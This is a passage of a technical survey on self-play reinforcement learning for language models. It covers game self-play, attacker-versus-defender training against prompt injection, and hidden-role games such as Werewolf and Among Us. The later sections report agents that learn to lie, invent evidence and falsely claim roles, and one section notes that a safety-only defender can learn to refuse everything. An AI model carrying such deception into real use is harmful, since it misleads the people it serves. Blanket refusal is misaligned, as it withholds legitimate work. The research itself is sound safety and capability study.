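Each run lasted 400 steps and took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs for Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models to imitate 25,000 winning game records that the larger Qwen3-32B produced by playing itself. The average scores, in percent, were:

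| Model | Before | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 |

Doubling the number of expert games left Qwen3-4B-Base's score after imitation training at 39.7. Over three random seeds, SPIRAL averaged 44.5 ± 0.5 and imitation averaged 39.6 ± 0.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

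The model also became better at the games. Its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over the three games, rose from 18.2% to 47.1%, compared with 39.1% for the imitation model. On harder versions that neither model had seen, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5 by 5 board, SPIRAL's win rate was 36.1% and the imitation model's was 18.4%.

To check whether an improving opponent matters, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. Self-play on this game alone raised the benchmark average from 34.0 to 43.4. Training against Mistral-Small-3 lowered it to 29.6, and training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite left it almost unchanged at 33.4. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. The model trained against Gemini won no games against it at step 16 but won 62.5% at step 384. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model found weaknesses in one opponent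 and then stopped learning anything general.

The self-play model won between 50% and 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the challenge kept pace with the model, but a model that was not improving would get the same result. The games against Gemini are better evidence of improvement. The paper reports only win rates, which don't measure exploitability, meaning how much a best response could win against the model. A single hand of Kuhn poker has only 12 decision situations, so sampling the model's moves in each would give a good estimate of its exploitability in that game.

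### Earlier and later methods

SPAG (2024) had already trained a language model by self-play on one word game, Adversarial Taboo, in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word. The model first played a large set of games, then trained offline on the stored records. SPIRAL uses several games and updates the model continuously, so the opponent improves during training.

SPIRAL gives every move in a game the same credit. To address this, MARSHAL, called MARS in its 2025 version, adapts GRPO to games with many turns and estimates a separate advantage for each turn. It also normalizes the advantages separately for each role.

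*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on three games in which players converse freely. In Don't Say It, each player tries to make the other say a secret word. In Negotiation, the players trade resources, and in Two Dollar, they bargain over a fixed sum. The table gives average win rates for Qwen3-4B-Base against GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models. The last column gives the average on eight reasoning benchmarks. DEPT is the paper's own method.

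| Method | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 31.1 |
| SPAG | 26.2 | 16.8 | 25.5 | 35.1 |
| GRPO | 42.0 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| MARS | 40.9 | 20.7 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| SPIRAL | 45.9 | 16.8 | 27.7 | 34.7 |
| DEPT | 56.7 | 32.4 | 34.1 | 38.7 |

Crediting each turn separately, as MARS does, made little difference. MARS did better than SPIRAL at Negotiation, worse at Don't Say It and level at Two Dollar. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, even the older SPAG beat SPIRAL at Don't Say It, by 41.2% to 37.9%.

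### When self-play stalls

During SPIRAL-style training on Negotiation, Wang and colleagues noticed that rewards and game length rose while the win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. Nearly all self-play games had started to end the same way. If one role always loses, its baseline settles at −1, so every loss has an advantage of zero and the model gets no signal to try anything else. An open action space makes this worse, because the model is unlikely to find a winning argument by chance.

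Dual-scale evolutionary policy training (DEPT) tries to detect this state and push the model out of it. It first measures how varied the outcomes are, using the shares $p_o$ of wins, draws and losses:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3} \sum_o p_o \log p_o$$

$H$ is 1 when the three outcomes are equally common and 0 when every game ends the same way. The method also keeps two baselines per role, a fast one with a decay rate of 0.5 and a slow one with 0.95. When training stands still, the two agree. Both signals go into a coefficient that sets how strongly to intervene:

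$$\lambda = \big(1 - \tanh|b^{\text{fast}} - b^{\text{slow}}|\big)\sqrt{1 - H}$$

DEPT subtracts the baseline $(1-\lambda)\, b^{\text{slow}} + \lambda V$. $V$ is the highest value the role's fast baseline has reached if the game ended in the most common way, and the lowest if it ended in any other way.

Suppose a role has lost every recent game, so both baselines are at −1, $H$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1. If its fast baseline once reached +0.2, each further loss has an advantage of −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, whereas SPIRAL would give 0. Training then makes the model's current play in that role less likely, and the model starts to try other things.

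DEPT improved on the strongest competitor in all three games, although the 4-billion-parameter model still won only 17.8% of Negotiation games against GPT-5.1. It also has a theoretical weakness, because its baseline depends on how the game ended, and therefore on the replies, which in effect changes the training objective. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and DEPT cannot distinguish a solved game of this kind from a stalled one, so it could penalize perfect play. The risk is smaller in conversational games, where nobody knows what perfect play looks like.

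### Generated games

The other limit on this kind of training is the small number of games. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new games from templates based on the three in SPIRAL. In each template, the code that assigns rewards and hides private information is fixed, and the model writes only the rules, such as which moves are legal and who has won. This prevents a faulty game from revealing hidden cards or rewarding both players.

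A second model, from a different family, then implements the same written rules without seeing the first version. The program plays both versions from the same random seeds and rejects the game if any result differs. This process produced 26 new games and, with changes to their rules, size and notation, 336 verified variants.

SPIRAL's baselines don't suit so many variants. If each step collected 128 games, a given variant would come up about once every 2.6 steps, and at a decay rate of 0.95, half the weight in its baseline would come from results more than about 35 steps old. Li and colleagues replaced it with a baseline called CRAB, which combines two estimates:

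$$b = \frac{K' \bar{y} + \kappa\, m}{K' + \kappa}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the $K'$ other games in the current batch with the same rules and role. The prediction $m$ comes from a simple model fitted to earlier results across all the variants, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. In the main runs, the model played each variant five times per step, leaving four other games, and $\kappa$ was 4, so the average and the prediction had equal weight. If the four other games averaged +0.5 and the prediction was +0.1, the baseline would be 0.3. CRAB then adds an estimate of how good each position is, so moves in the same game can receive different credit.

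Qwen3-4B-Base was first trained to imitate games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play with CRAB then raised the average to 64.9, a larger gain than self-play with SPIRAL's role baselines gave.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with SPIRAL, drops the opponent. Its model writes training environments as computer programs and then learns to solve them. As the designer, the model is rewarded for how much a hint raises the solver's score, so impossible or trivial environments earn nothing. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored 5.3 points higher on eight benchmarks than the best method with a fixed set of environments.

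### Does skill at games transfer to reasoning?

SPIRAL improved mathematics scores without training on any mathematics, which suggests that skills learned through self-play in games transfer to mathematics. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 34.0 to 44.5, while ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised it to 46.0. Self-play after the mathematics training raised it further, to 47.9.

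Liu and colleagues attribute this to reasoning habits that carry over from the games to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 Kuhn poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, but it calculated expected values in 78% of the games and only 28% of the solutions. The similar rates for working through cases don't show that the model learned this habit from the games, because it is a standard way to solve mathematics problems and the model had probably seen it often in pretraining.

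Other results suggest that the games mostly bring out abilities the model already has. Models that had already learned to answer questions or reason at length gained only 1.4 to 2.0 points, compared with 8 to 10.5 for the base models. The choice of game also mattered less than one would expect if each taught its own skill. The average score was 40.0 after training on negotiation alone, 41.3 on tic-tac-toe and 43.4 on Kuhn poker. Training on tic-tac-toe and poker together gave 41.3, less than poker alone. A model can also learn to win without any transfer to other tasks, as the one that trained against Gemini did.

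GameSmith provides the most direct test. Its teacher, Qwen3-32B, also produced reasoning text unrelated to games, and imitating this text gave an average of 60.8. Imitating the same amount of text from the three SPIRAL games gave 60.6, and from the generated games 62.5. About 15 of the 17 points gained from imitation therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning on any subject. The generated games added almost 2 points, and self-play another 2.4. These gains are much smaller than SPIRAL's headline result, and they come from a model that had already learned to reason step by step.

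### Attackers and defenders

Safety researchers use self-play to make models harder to misuse. An attacker model tries to make a defender model break its rules. OpenAI has done this at the largest scale reported so far, to protect its models against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model that it uses only internally (*GPT-Red*, 2026). In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how it was trained. In each round, the program chooses a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker, and one part of the task's material that the attacker may change. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. Automatic checks give no reward for attempts that break the rules. The defender then carries on with its task,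 and both models are updated.

The attacker earns a reward when the defender fails in the intended way. The defender earns one for both resisting the attack and completing its original task. Their rewards are therefore often not exact opposites, which makes the game only approximately zero-sum. The task requirement is needed because a defender rewarded only for safety can refuse everything. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reflections and Fragments* that refusing every request is an optimal strategy in the pure safety game, though useless in practice.

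GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. Smaller experiments gave results similar to SPIRAL's. Defenders became more robust, and did so faster, when the attacker learned alongside them than when it was frozen. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders at once. They also tested attackers and defenders saved at different points in a run against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, which suggests that they had not forgotten how to beat older opponents.

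OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own messages. On the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark, it fails a sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it attacked GPT-5.6 through third-party material in scenarios outside its training. On kinds of attack and task kept out of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts, depending on the category. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals.

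These are the company's own measurements, and most use GPT-Red, the attacker whose output GPT-5.6 trained on. GPT-Red can adapt during an attempt, but its training ended before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. An exploiter trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a stricter test.

### Should opposing roles share weights?

SPIRAL uses the same weights for both players, which saves memory and keeps them evenly matched, because any improvement in one role also changes the opponent. Both roles need much the same skills in tic-tac-toe or poker, but attackers and defenders need different ones. If an attacker and a defender share weights, the model that users receive has also been trained to attack.

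*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender. It reports that the model's attacks stayed varied, whereas a model trained only as an attacker settled on a few types. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders cannot get at the harmful skills GPT-Red learned.

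One compromise is to freeze a single model and train a separate LoRA adapter for each role. The developer can then release the defender's adapter and keep the attacker's private. La Malfa and colleagues trained three models this way, and both roles improved, including on goals not seen in training.

When the attacker and defender have separate weights, the training schedule has to keep them balanced. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) alternates between updating the attacker and the defender every 10 steps. Half of the defender's training consists of harmless requests, and helpfulness counts as much as safety. The defender stops improving once the attacker's reward levels off. The method keeps the defender from that point because further training risks overfitting it to one attacker's narrow range of strategies.

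## Training for games with hidden roles

In a hidden-role game, a small team whose members know each other hides among a larger group, which has to find them by talking and voting. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains agents on a seven-player version of Werewolf. Two players are Werewolves. The other five, the village side, are a Seer, who can check one player each night, a Doctor, who can protect one player each night, and three Villagers with no special powers. Every night the Werewolves choose someone to kill, and every day the survivors speak in turn and vote to eliminate a player. The village side wins when both Werewolves are out, and the Werewolves win when they make up half of the remaining players. In Avalon, the hidden players sabotage missions, and in Among Us, an imposter kills crewmates while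 they carry out tasks around a map.

### Why talk makes training harder

Players in these games mostly talk. When Xu and colleagues made five agents stay silent during discussions, the agents won 4% to 6% of games on the village side, compared with 16% to 30% when they could speak.

Talk is also most of the evidence, and how much a player can infer from a statement depends on how the other team lies. Suppose a Villager hears another player claim to be the Seer. Before the claim, the chance that this player is the Seer is 1 in 6, and the chance that they are a Werewolf is 2 in 6. If only the real Seer ever makes this claim, it proves that the speaker is the Seer. If each Werewolf makes it as often as the Seer does, the speaker is a Werewolf with probability 2/3. As the Werewolves learn, the same claim can therefore change from proof of innocence to evidence of guilt. The meaning of a bet in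 poker also depends on the opponent's strategy, but poker has a short list of possible bets, and the players know the odds of every hand.

Teams add another difficulty. The two sides have opposite interests, but the village can't act as a single player because its members don't know who their teammates are and can't confer in private. The guarantee that all equilibria are interchangeable holds only for two players, so a village team can settle on a poor convention, or on one that fails with unfamiliar teammates.

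### Choosing among candidate statements

Language models also have habits that opponents can exploit. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then make a move. In all 100 games it correctly concluded that it should choose at random, but still favoured rock. In Werewolf, a prompted agent tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, so a Doctor who always protected Player 0 could have exploited it.

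Their method, which dates from 2023, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a much smaller network to choose among its suggestions:

1. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorts the record of the game into facts, probable truths and probable lies, and guesses each player's role.
2. It proposes three actions. It writes speeches one at a time, with an instruction to make each strategically different from the earlier ones.
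3. An embedding model turns the situation and the candidates into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
4. The small network compares the vectors and gives each candidate a probability. The program draws one and plays it.
5. After many games, a multi-agent version of PPO updates the small network. A win earns 100 points and a loss costs 100, with small bonuses for steps such as voting for a Werewolf.

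In every game, four seats use the learning network and three use fixed policies from a population. The population starts with six prompted agents, some with set styles such as "quiet follower" or "aggressive accuser", and grows as training adds past versions of the network.

After training, the agent chose its first-night victims almost uniformly. A Doctor does best by protecting itself on the first night, and the trained agent did so 94% of the time, compared with 62% for the prompted agent. In a tournament against four other agents, with 100 games per pairing, the trained agent had the highest win rate on both sides. One opponent chose from 13 hand-written actions, such as claiming to be the Seer, and the other three relied on prompting alone.

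Xu and colleagues also recruited 160 people to play. When the trained agent played with six humans, it won 36% of games on the village side and 67% as a Werewolf. A human in the same seat won 38% and 66%, and the prompted agent won 29% and 54%. The trained agent roughly matched average recruits rather than experts, and the human players knew which player was the AI.

The table shows win rates, in percent, for weaker versions of the agent playing against the full one:

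| Version | Village side | Werewolf side |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30 | 70 |
| Trained by self-play only, without the population | 26 | 66 |
| Small network chooses votes and night actions, not speeches | 28 | 66 |
| Language model chooses among its own three candidates | 23 | 61 |
| Language model proposes a single action | 22 | 61 |
| Single action and no guessing of roles | 16 | 54 |

Proposing three candidates made little difference when the language model also chose among them, because its habits affected the choice too. Using the small network for speeches added 2 points on the village side and 4 on the Werewolf side. Xu and colleagues suggest that the village side gained less because Villagers can simply be honest, while Werewolves need to lie convincingly. The errors are 2 to 5 points, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

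The abstraction keeps only the three candidates, so the small network can't learn to make a good bluff if the language model never proposes one. The Werewolf agents also sometimes revealed their role, because the language model had to reason as a Werewolf and then speak as a Villager in the same reply. Keeping the two parts separate lets the small network work with other language models. It raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35% without further training.

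### Grouping speech into latent strategies

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, train the language model itself, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, latent space policy optimization, sorts speeches into a few types, solves the smaller game that results and then trains the model towards the solution. Each round has five steps:

1. The model plays 1,000 games against itself. At each turn to speak, it writes three different speeches, and the program plays one at random.
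2. An embedding model turns the speeches into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones, separately for each role. Each group is a latent strategy, such as pretending to be a Villager. The first round has three groups for Werewolves and two for every other role, and each later round adds one.
3. A solver looks for an equilibrium of a simplified Werewolf in which players choose a group instead of speaking. Votes and night actions stay the same.
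4. The program ranks the three speeches from each turn by the solver's values for their groups. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the preferred speech more likely relative to the rejected one.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round, and may produce new kinds of speech.

The solver uses counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for poker. For each action $a$, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy $\sigma_t$:

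$$R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + u_t(a) - u(\sigma_t)$$

It then plays each action with a positive total regret in proportion to that total. If three groups have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. Since Werewolf is too large to search completely, a neural network estimates the regrets. Xu and colleagues write that DPO should prefer speeches with lower regret, but in their formula a higher regret means a better action, so this is probably a wording error.

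In one group of Werewolf speeches from the first round, players accidentally revealed their role. That group later disappeared, and new ones emerged in which Werewolves posed as the Seer with invented results or defended a teammate by casting suspicion on someone else. Against the final version of the agent, the win rate as Werewolves rose from 54% after the first round to 63% and then 73%, while the win rate on the village side rose from 18% to 23% and then 27%.

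Four other agents played against the final version. The strongest was the 2023 agent that chooses among candidates, which won 69% as Werewolves and 25% on the village side. The new method did 4 and 2 points better, well within the errors of roughly 10 points. Xu and colleagues report one ablation, after a single round of training, in which they skipped fine-tuning and only prompted the model with sample speeches from the chosen group. The win rate fell from 70% to 63% as Werewolves and from 30% to 25% on the village side, also within the errors.

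Grouping speeches loses a lot of detail. By the third round there are five groups for Werewolves and four for each other role. With seven players, that is too few to record both the kind of speech and the person it is about, so the solver probably can't distinguish accusations against different players. It also can't detect when a player contradicts an earlier claim. The language model still receives the full conversation, but the values used to train it come from the simplified game.

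Counterfactual regret minimization is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but this version of Werewolf has seven players. The solver may therefore not have found an equilibrium even of the simplified game. The experiments also don't include an opponent trained specifically to beat the final agent.

### Rewarding changes in belief

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to free-form speech, without a list of options. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a simplified Among Us, in which four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms on a small grid. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the imposter. When a player reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, in messages of up to 20 tokens, and then everyone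 votes. Players can talk about what they saw, such as someone leaving the room where the body lay, so they have more evidence than in Werewolf.

The result of the game is a weak signal for any single message, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two signals:

1. Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. It records the probability that each one gives to the true imposter, $q$.
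2. A listening loss, $-\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$, trains each crewmate to raise this probability, given everything it has seen and heard, $\tau$. The program knows who the imposter is, so no human labels are necessary.
3. A speaking reward, $B_t - B_{t'}$, goes to the crewmate who has just spoken. $B$ is the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities, and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey.

Suppose three living crewmates give the true imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a total of 0.9. If the next message raises these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the total rises to 1.4 and the speaker earns the difference, 0.5. For imposters, the speaking reward has the opposite sign, so an imposter gains by moving suspicion onto someone else.

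Before training, this model and a larger one with 7 billion parameters both won less than 20% of games. Reinforcement learning on game results alone helped considerably, but the model lost the ability to identify the imposter, even when it started from a version trained to do so, and voted for every player with equal probability. The listening loss produced another large improvement by teaching the model to draw conclusions from other players' messages. The speaking reward produced only a small one, and the model often shared its suspicions even without it. The complete method won twice as often as reinforcement learning on game results alone.

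Sarkar and colleagues also trained new imposters against the crew, then a new crew against those imposters, and so on. Over three random seeds, the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%. This tests robustness more directly than games against a few fixed agents. However, the imposters were small models trained by the same method, and a stronger opponent might do better.

When all the crewmates were trained at the same time, they sometimes learned to send empty messages and vote out whoever spoke, which was the imposter. This strategy won nearly every game in the first round of training, but it fails if the imposter also stays silent or if one crewmate talks normally. It is an extreme example of an arbitrary convention that works only with copies of the same agent. To prevent it, Sarkar and colleagues kept one crewmate fixed throughout training. They also had to tune the penalty for drifting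 from the original model, because messages became random tokens when the penalty was too weak.

This method keeps the full text of each message but measures each message's value by a single number, the change in belief about a question with a known answer, so it can't be applied directly to a conversation without such a question.

### Ordinary tasks as a hidden-role game

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, July 2026) uses a hidden-role game to get a reward for tasks that a program can't grade, such as writing summaries and stories. In its method, SpyRL, five copies of a model do the same task. Four "civilians" receive the full input, and the "spy" receives a version with one passage masked, usually 20% of the text. All five then read one another's work and vote on who the spy is. The program running the game chose the spy, so it can check every vote.

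Players earn a reward for a correct vote and a separate reward for their work. If the spy receives $m_u$ votes, civilian $j$ receives $m_j$, and the civilians average $\bar{m}$, the rewards for the work are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta(m_u - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u - \bar{m}) - \lambda(m_j - \bar{m})$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each part. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and two civilians get one each. Then $\bar{m}$ is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The two suspected civilians earn 0.125 each and the other two earn 1.125 each, so the total is zero. Players therefore gain by writing work that looks as though it came from someone with the full input. Training alternates between the writing and the voting.

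GPT-4o rated the trained Qwen3-8B above the untrained version in 75.4% of comparisons on summaries and 77.3% on creative writing. Ten doctoral students, who did not know which model wrote each story, ranked stories from the trained Qwen3-4B above those from the untrained version for at least 80% of prompts. Training with GPT-4o as the judge gave about the same quality, but the judging cost about $900.

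In the mathematics version, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 68.2% to 79.5% with a spy, but only to 71.6% without one. The role baselines from SPIRAL mattered even more than the spy. Without them, training lowered Qwen3-4B's average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 41.4% to 37.5%, whereas the full method raised it to 50.4%.

### Persuasion and concealment outside the game

These rewards teach models to persuade and conceal because doing so wins games. Xu and colleagues describe a Werewolf agent in the 2023 system that spoke last on a day when nobody had claimed to be the Seer. Since nobody could contradict it before the vote, it claimed to be the Seer and accused an innocent player. Another agent voted against a teammate whom others already suspected, to hide its own role.

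The crewmates in Among Us, who were trying to identify the imposter, also lied, often by inventing evidence. The speaking reward only measures whether players' beliefs move towards the right suspect, so an invented sighting can earn as much as a real one. Sarkar and colleagues are unsure whether larger models would do the same, because a small model may fail to remember what it saw. They call the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game, but did not test whether it appears there.

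The risk that behaviour learned in the game carries over to other tasks probably depends on which weights training changes. In the 2023 Werewolf system, training changes only the small network, so the language model works as before without it. Latent space policy optimization, the Among Us method and SpyRL change the language model's weights, so its behaviour in other tasks can change too.

SpyRL shows that such changes occur, although Wang and colleagues measured the quality of the model's output, not its honesty. After training on summaries, Qwen3-4B's stories beat those of the untrained model in 59.1% of comparisons. After training on stories, its summaries won between 51.8% and 56.1%, depending on the benchmark. Training on mathematics made the model worse at both, with win rates of about 41% for stories and 42% to 46% for summaries.

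The spy also gets more reward if it hides the gap in its input, which may teach the model to fill gaps with plausible inventions. Voting partly counteracts this because the civilians have the full text and can notice invented details. To test for this effect directly, one could give the model incomplete documents outside the game, before and after training, and compare how often it invents the missing part.

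Village players learn to detect deception. Their accuracy at identifying Werewolves rose from 59% to 72% over three rounds of latent space policy optimization. Xu and colleagues suggest that such agents could help people spot manipulative content, but their measurements come only from Werewolf.

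## Training against a population chosen by an equilibrium solver

The 2023 Werewolf agents trained against a store of fixed policies, and some methods for social dilemmas also keep past versions of the agent as opponents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculates how often each stored policy should appear as an opponent. It treats the choice among stored policies as a small game, finds an equilibrium of that game and trains the next policy against opponents drawn with the equilibrium's probabilities. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for small networks. Researchers have since adapted it to language models, often without changing the models' weights.

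### The procedure

For a two-player game in which both sides have the same options, the steps are:

1. Start a population with one or more policies.
2. Play every policy against every other one many times, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in which a player's only move is to pick a policy from the population. Solve it for an equilibrium, which is usually a mixture, such as policy A 60% of the time and policy B 40%.
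4. Train a new policy to earn as much as possible against an opponent who draws a policy from this mixture at the start of each game.
5. Add the new policy to the population, fill in its payoffs and go back to step 3.

If $\sigma_j$ is the weight of policy $\pi_j$ in the mixture, step 4 looks for

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_j \sigma_j\, U(\pi, \pi_j)$$

Training a best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because the opponents no longer change. The "oracle" in the method's name is whatever procedure supplies the best response. The method outputs the final mixture of policies, not the last policy trained.

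In a finite two-player zero-sum game with an exact oracle, the procedure can stop when the best response earns no more than the value of the game. No policy can then earn more against the mixture, so the mixture is an equilibrium strategy of the full game. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) points out that with an approximate oracle, the algorithm ends only in an approximate equilibrium. If training fails to find a better policy, one may still exist that the training was too weak to find.

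### Rock-paper-scissors from a single policy

Suppose the population starts with a player who always chooses rock, and a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. The payoff tables in the three rounds are

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows and columns are rock, paper and scissors in that order, and each entry is the row player's payoff.

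| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock 100% | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper 100% | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None earns more than 0 | 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so the solver gives rock no weight. The mixture is still as exploitable as in round 1, because scissors always beats it. Exploitability drops to 0 only when scissors, the last strategy, joins the population. Lanctot and colleagues call this the worst case, since the method had to list every strategy in the game. Researchers hope that in larger games an equilibrium needs only a small share of the possible strategies, but Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2024 that some zero-sum games can require an exponential number of rounds.

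### Only the mixture differs

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods follow the same procedure and differ only in the opponents they use in step 4:

| Method | The new policy trains against |
|---|---|
| Self-play | The current copy of itself |
| Iterated best response | The latest finished policy |
| Fictitious play | All finished policies, equally often |
| Double oracle | An equilibrium mixture of the finished policies |

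In rock-paper-scissors, iterated best response cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors, and its latest policy always has an exploitability of 1. Fictitious play does better but adds policies it already has. Against half rock and half paper, paper averages 0.5 and scissors 0, so fictitious play adds a second copy of paper. Scissors and paper then tie as best responses. If it adds scissors next, the mixture's exploitability over the first four rounds is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

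Double oracle gets to 0 sooner, but in round 2 its mixture contains only paper, so a new policy learns nothing about playing against rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy a minimum probability. In Leduc poker, which uses six cards and two rounds of betting, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than that of a neural version of fictitious play, but later levelled off at a higher value. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents.

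### The cost of the payoff table

A population of 20 policies has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairings. Filling the payoff table with 400 games per pairing takes 76,000 games. If each game is scored +1 or −1, the standard deviation is at most 1, so the standard error of each pairing's average score is at most 1/√400 = 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many games. If a game between language models takes ten replies, the 76,000 games take 760,000 replies. A 21st policy adds 20 pairings, or 8,000 games.

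Small errors in the measured payoffs can change the equilibrium mixture completely. Suppose two policies are equally good, but one appears to beat the other by 0.05 per game. The equilibrium of the measured payoff table then puts all its weight on that policy. This does no harm against these two policies, but the next policy trains against only one of them.

One solution is to avoid building the payoff table. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, adjust the mixture over stored opponents while the new policy trains against it, so the same games produce both. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, they report a 50-fold reduction in running time with similar exploitability. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) also aims to remove the separate games used to fill the table.

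Work on double oracle has looked at another source of waste, which is solving the small game again whenever a policy joins. Online double oracle instead updates the mixture all the time, multiplying each policy's weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is the policy's latest payoff and $\eta$ a step size. When a newcomer arrives, however, it resets all the weights to be equal. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, give the newcomer the weight it would have earned by being there from the start. After $\tau$ rounds, the weight of policy $s$ is

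$$w(s) = e^{\eta \tau\, U(s, \bar{y})}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the opponent's average mixture so far. Nobody has to replay the earlier rounds, because a policy's total payoff over them equals $\tau$ times its payoff against the average. In their example, two policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the newcomer's is 3. The new mixture is 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each policy 1/3.

Wang and colleagues prove that exploitability after $T$ rounds with $k$ policies is at most proportional to $\sqrt{k/T}$, compared with $\sqrt{k \ln k / T}$ for online double oracle. The proof assumes that newly added policies don't get too much weight in the mixture, which the experiments support but the theory does not guarantee. The proof also covers only exploitation by policies already in the population. In experiments on matrix games, poker and the card game Goofspiel, giving the reconstructed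 history less influence often worked better than using it in full.

### New policies as fine-tuned weights

A language model can supply a new policy as a set of weights, a written instruction or a program. Fine-tuning weights is closest to the original method. A copy of the model trains by reinforcement learning against the mixture, and the result is saved as a LoRA adapter.

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026), which is not about populations, gives an idea of the compute required. It trains rank-16 adapters with GRPO, and each best response takes 15 update steps of 400 sampled answers each, or 6,000 in total. At that rate, growing a population from 1 to 20 policies would take 114,000 answers, and more in games with several turns. Measuring the payoffs could therefore take about as much compute as the training.

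Fine-tuned copies may also be too similar to be useful opponents. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained five adapters on one frozen Qwen3 model. Its diversity measure, the Vendi score, roughly counts the distinct members of a population, so here it ranges from 1 to 5. Five adapters trained independently scored 1.04. A method that pushes the members apart raised the score to 1.85, and accuracy fell from 42.3% to 41.3%. The differences were mostly in style, and the work did not use an equilibrium solver. PSRO needs policies that win and lose against different opponents, which differences in style may not provide.

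### New policies as written instructions

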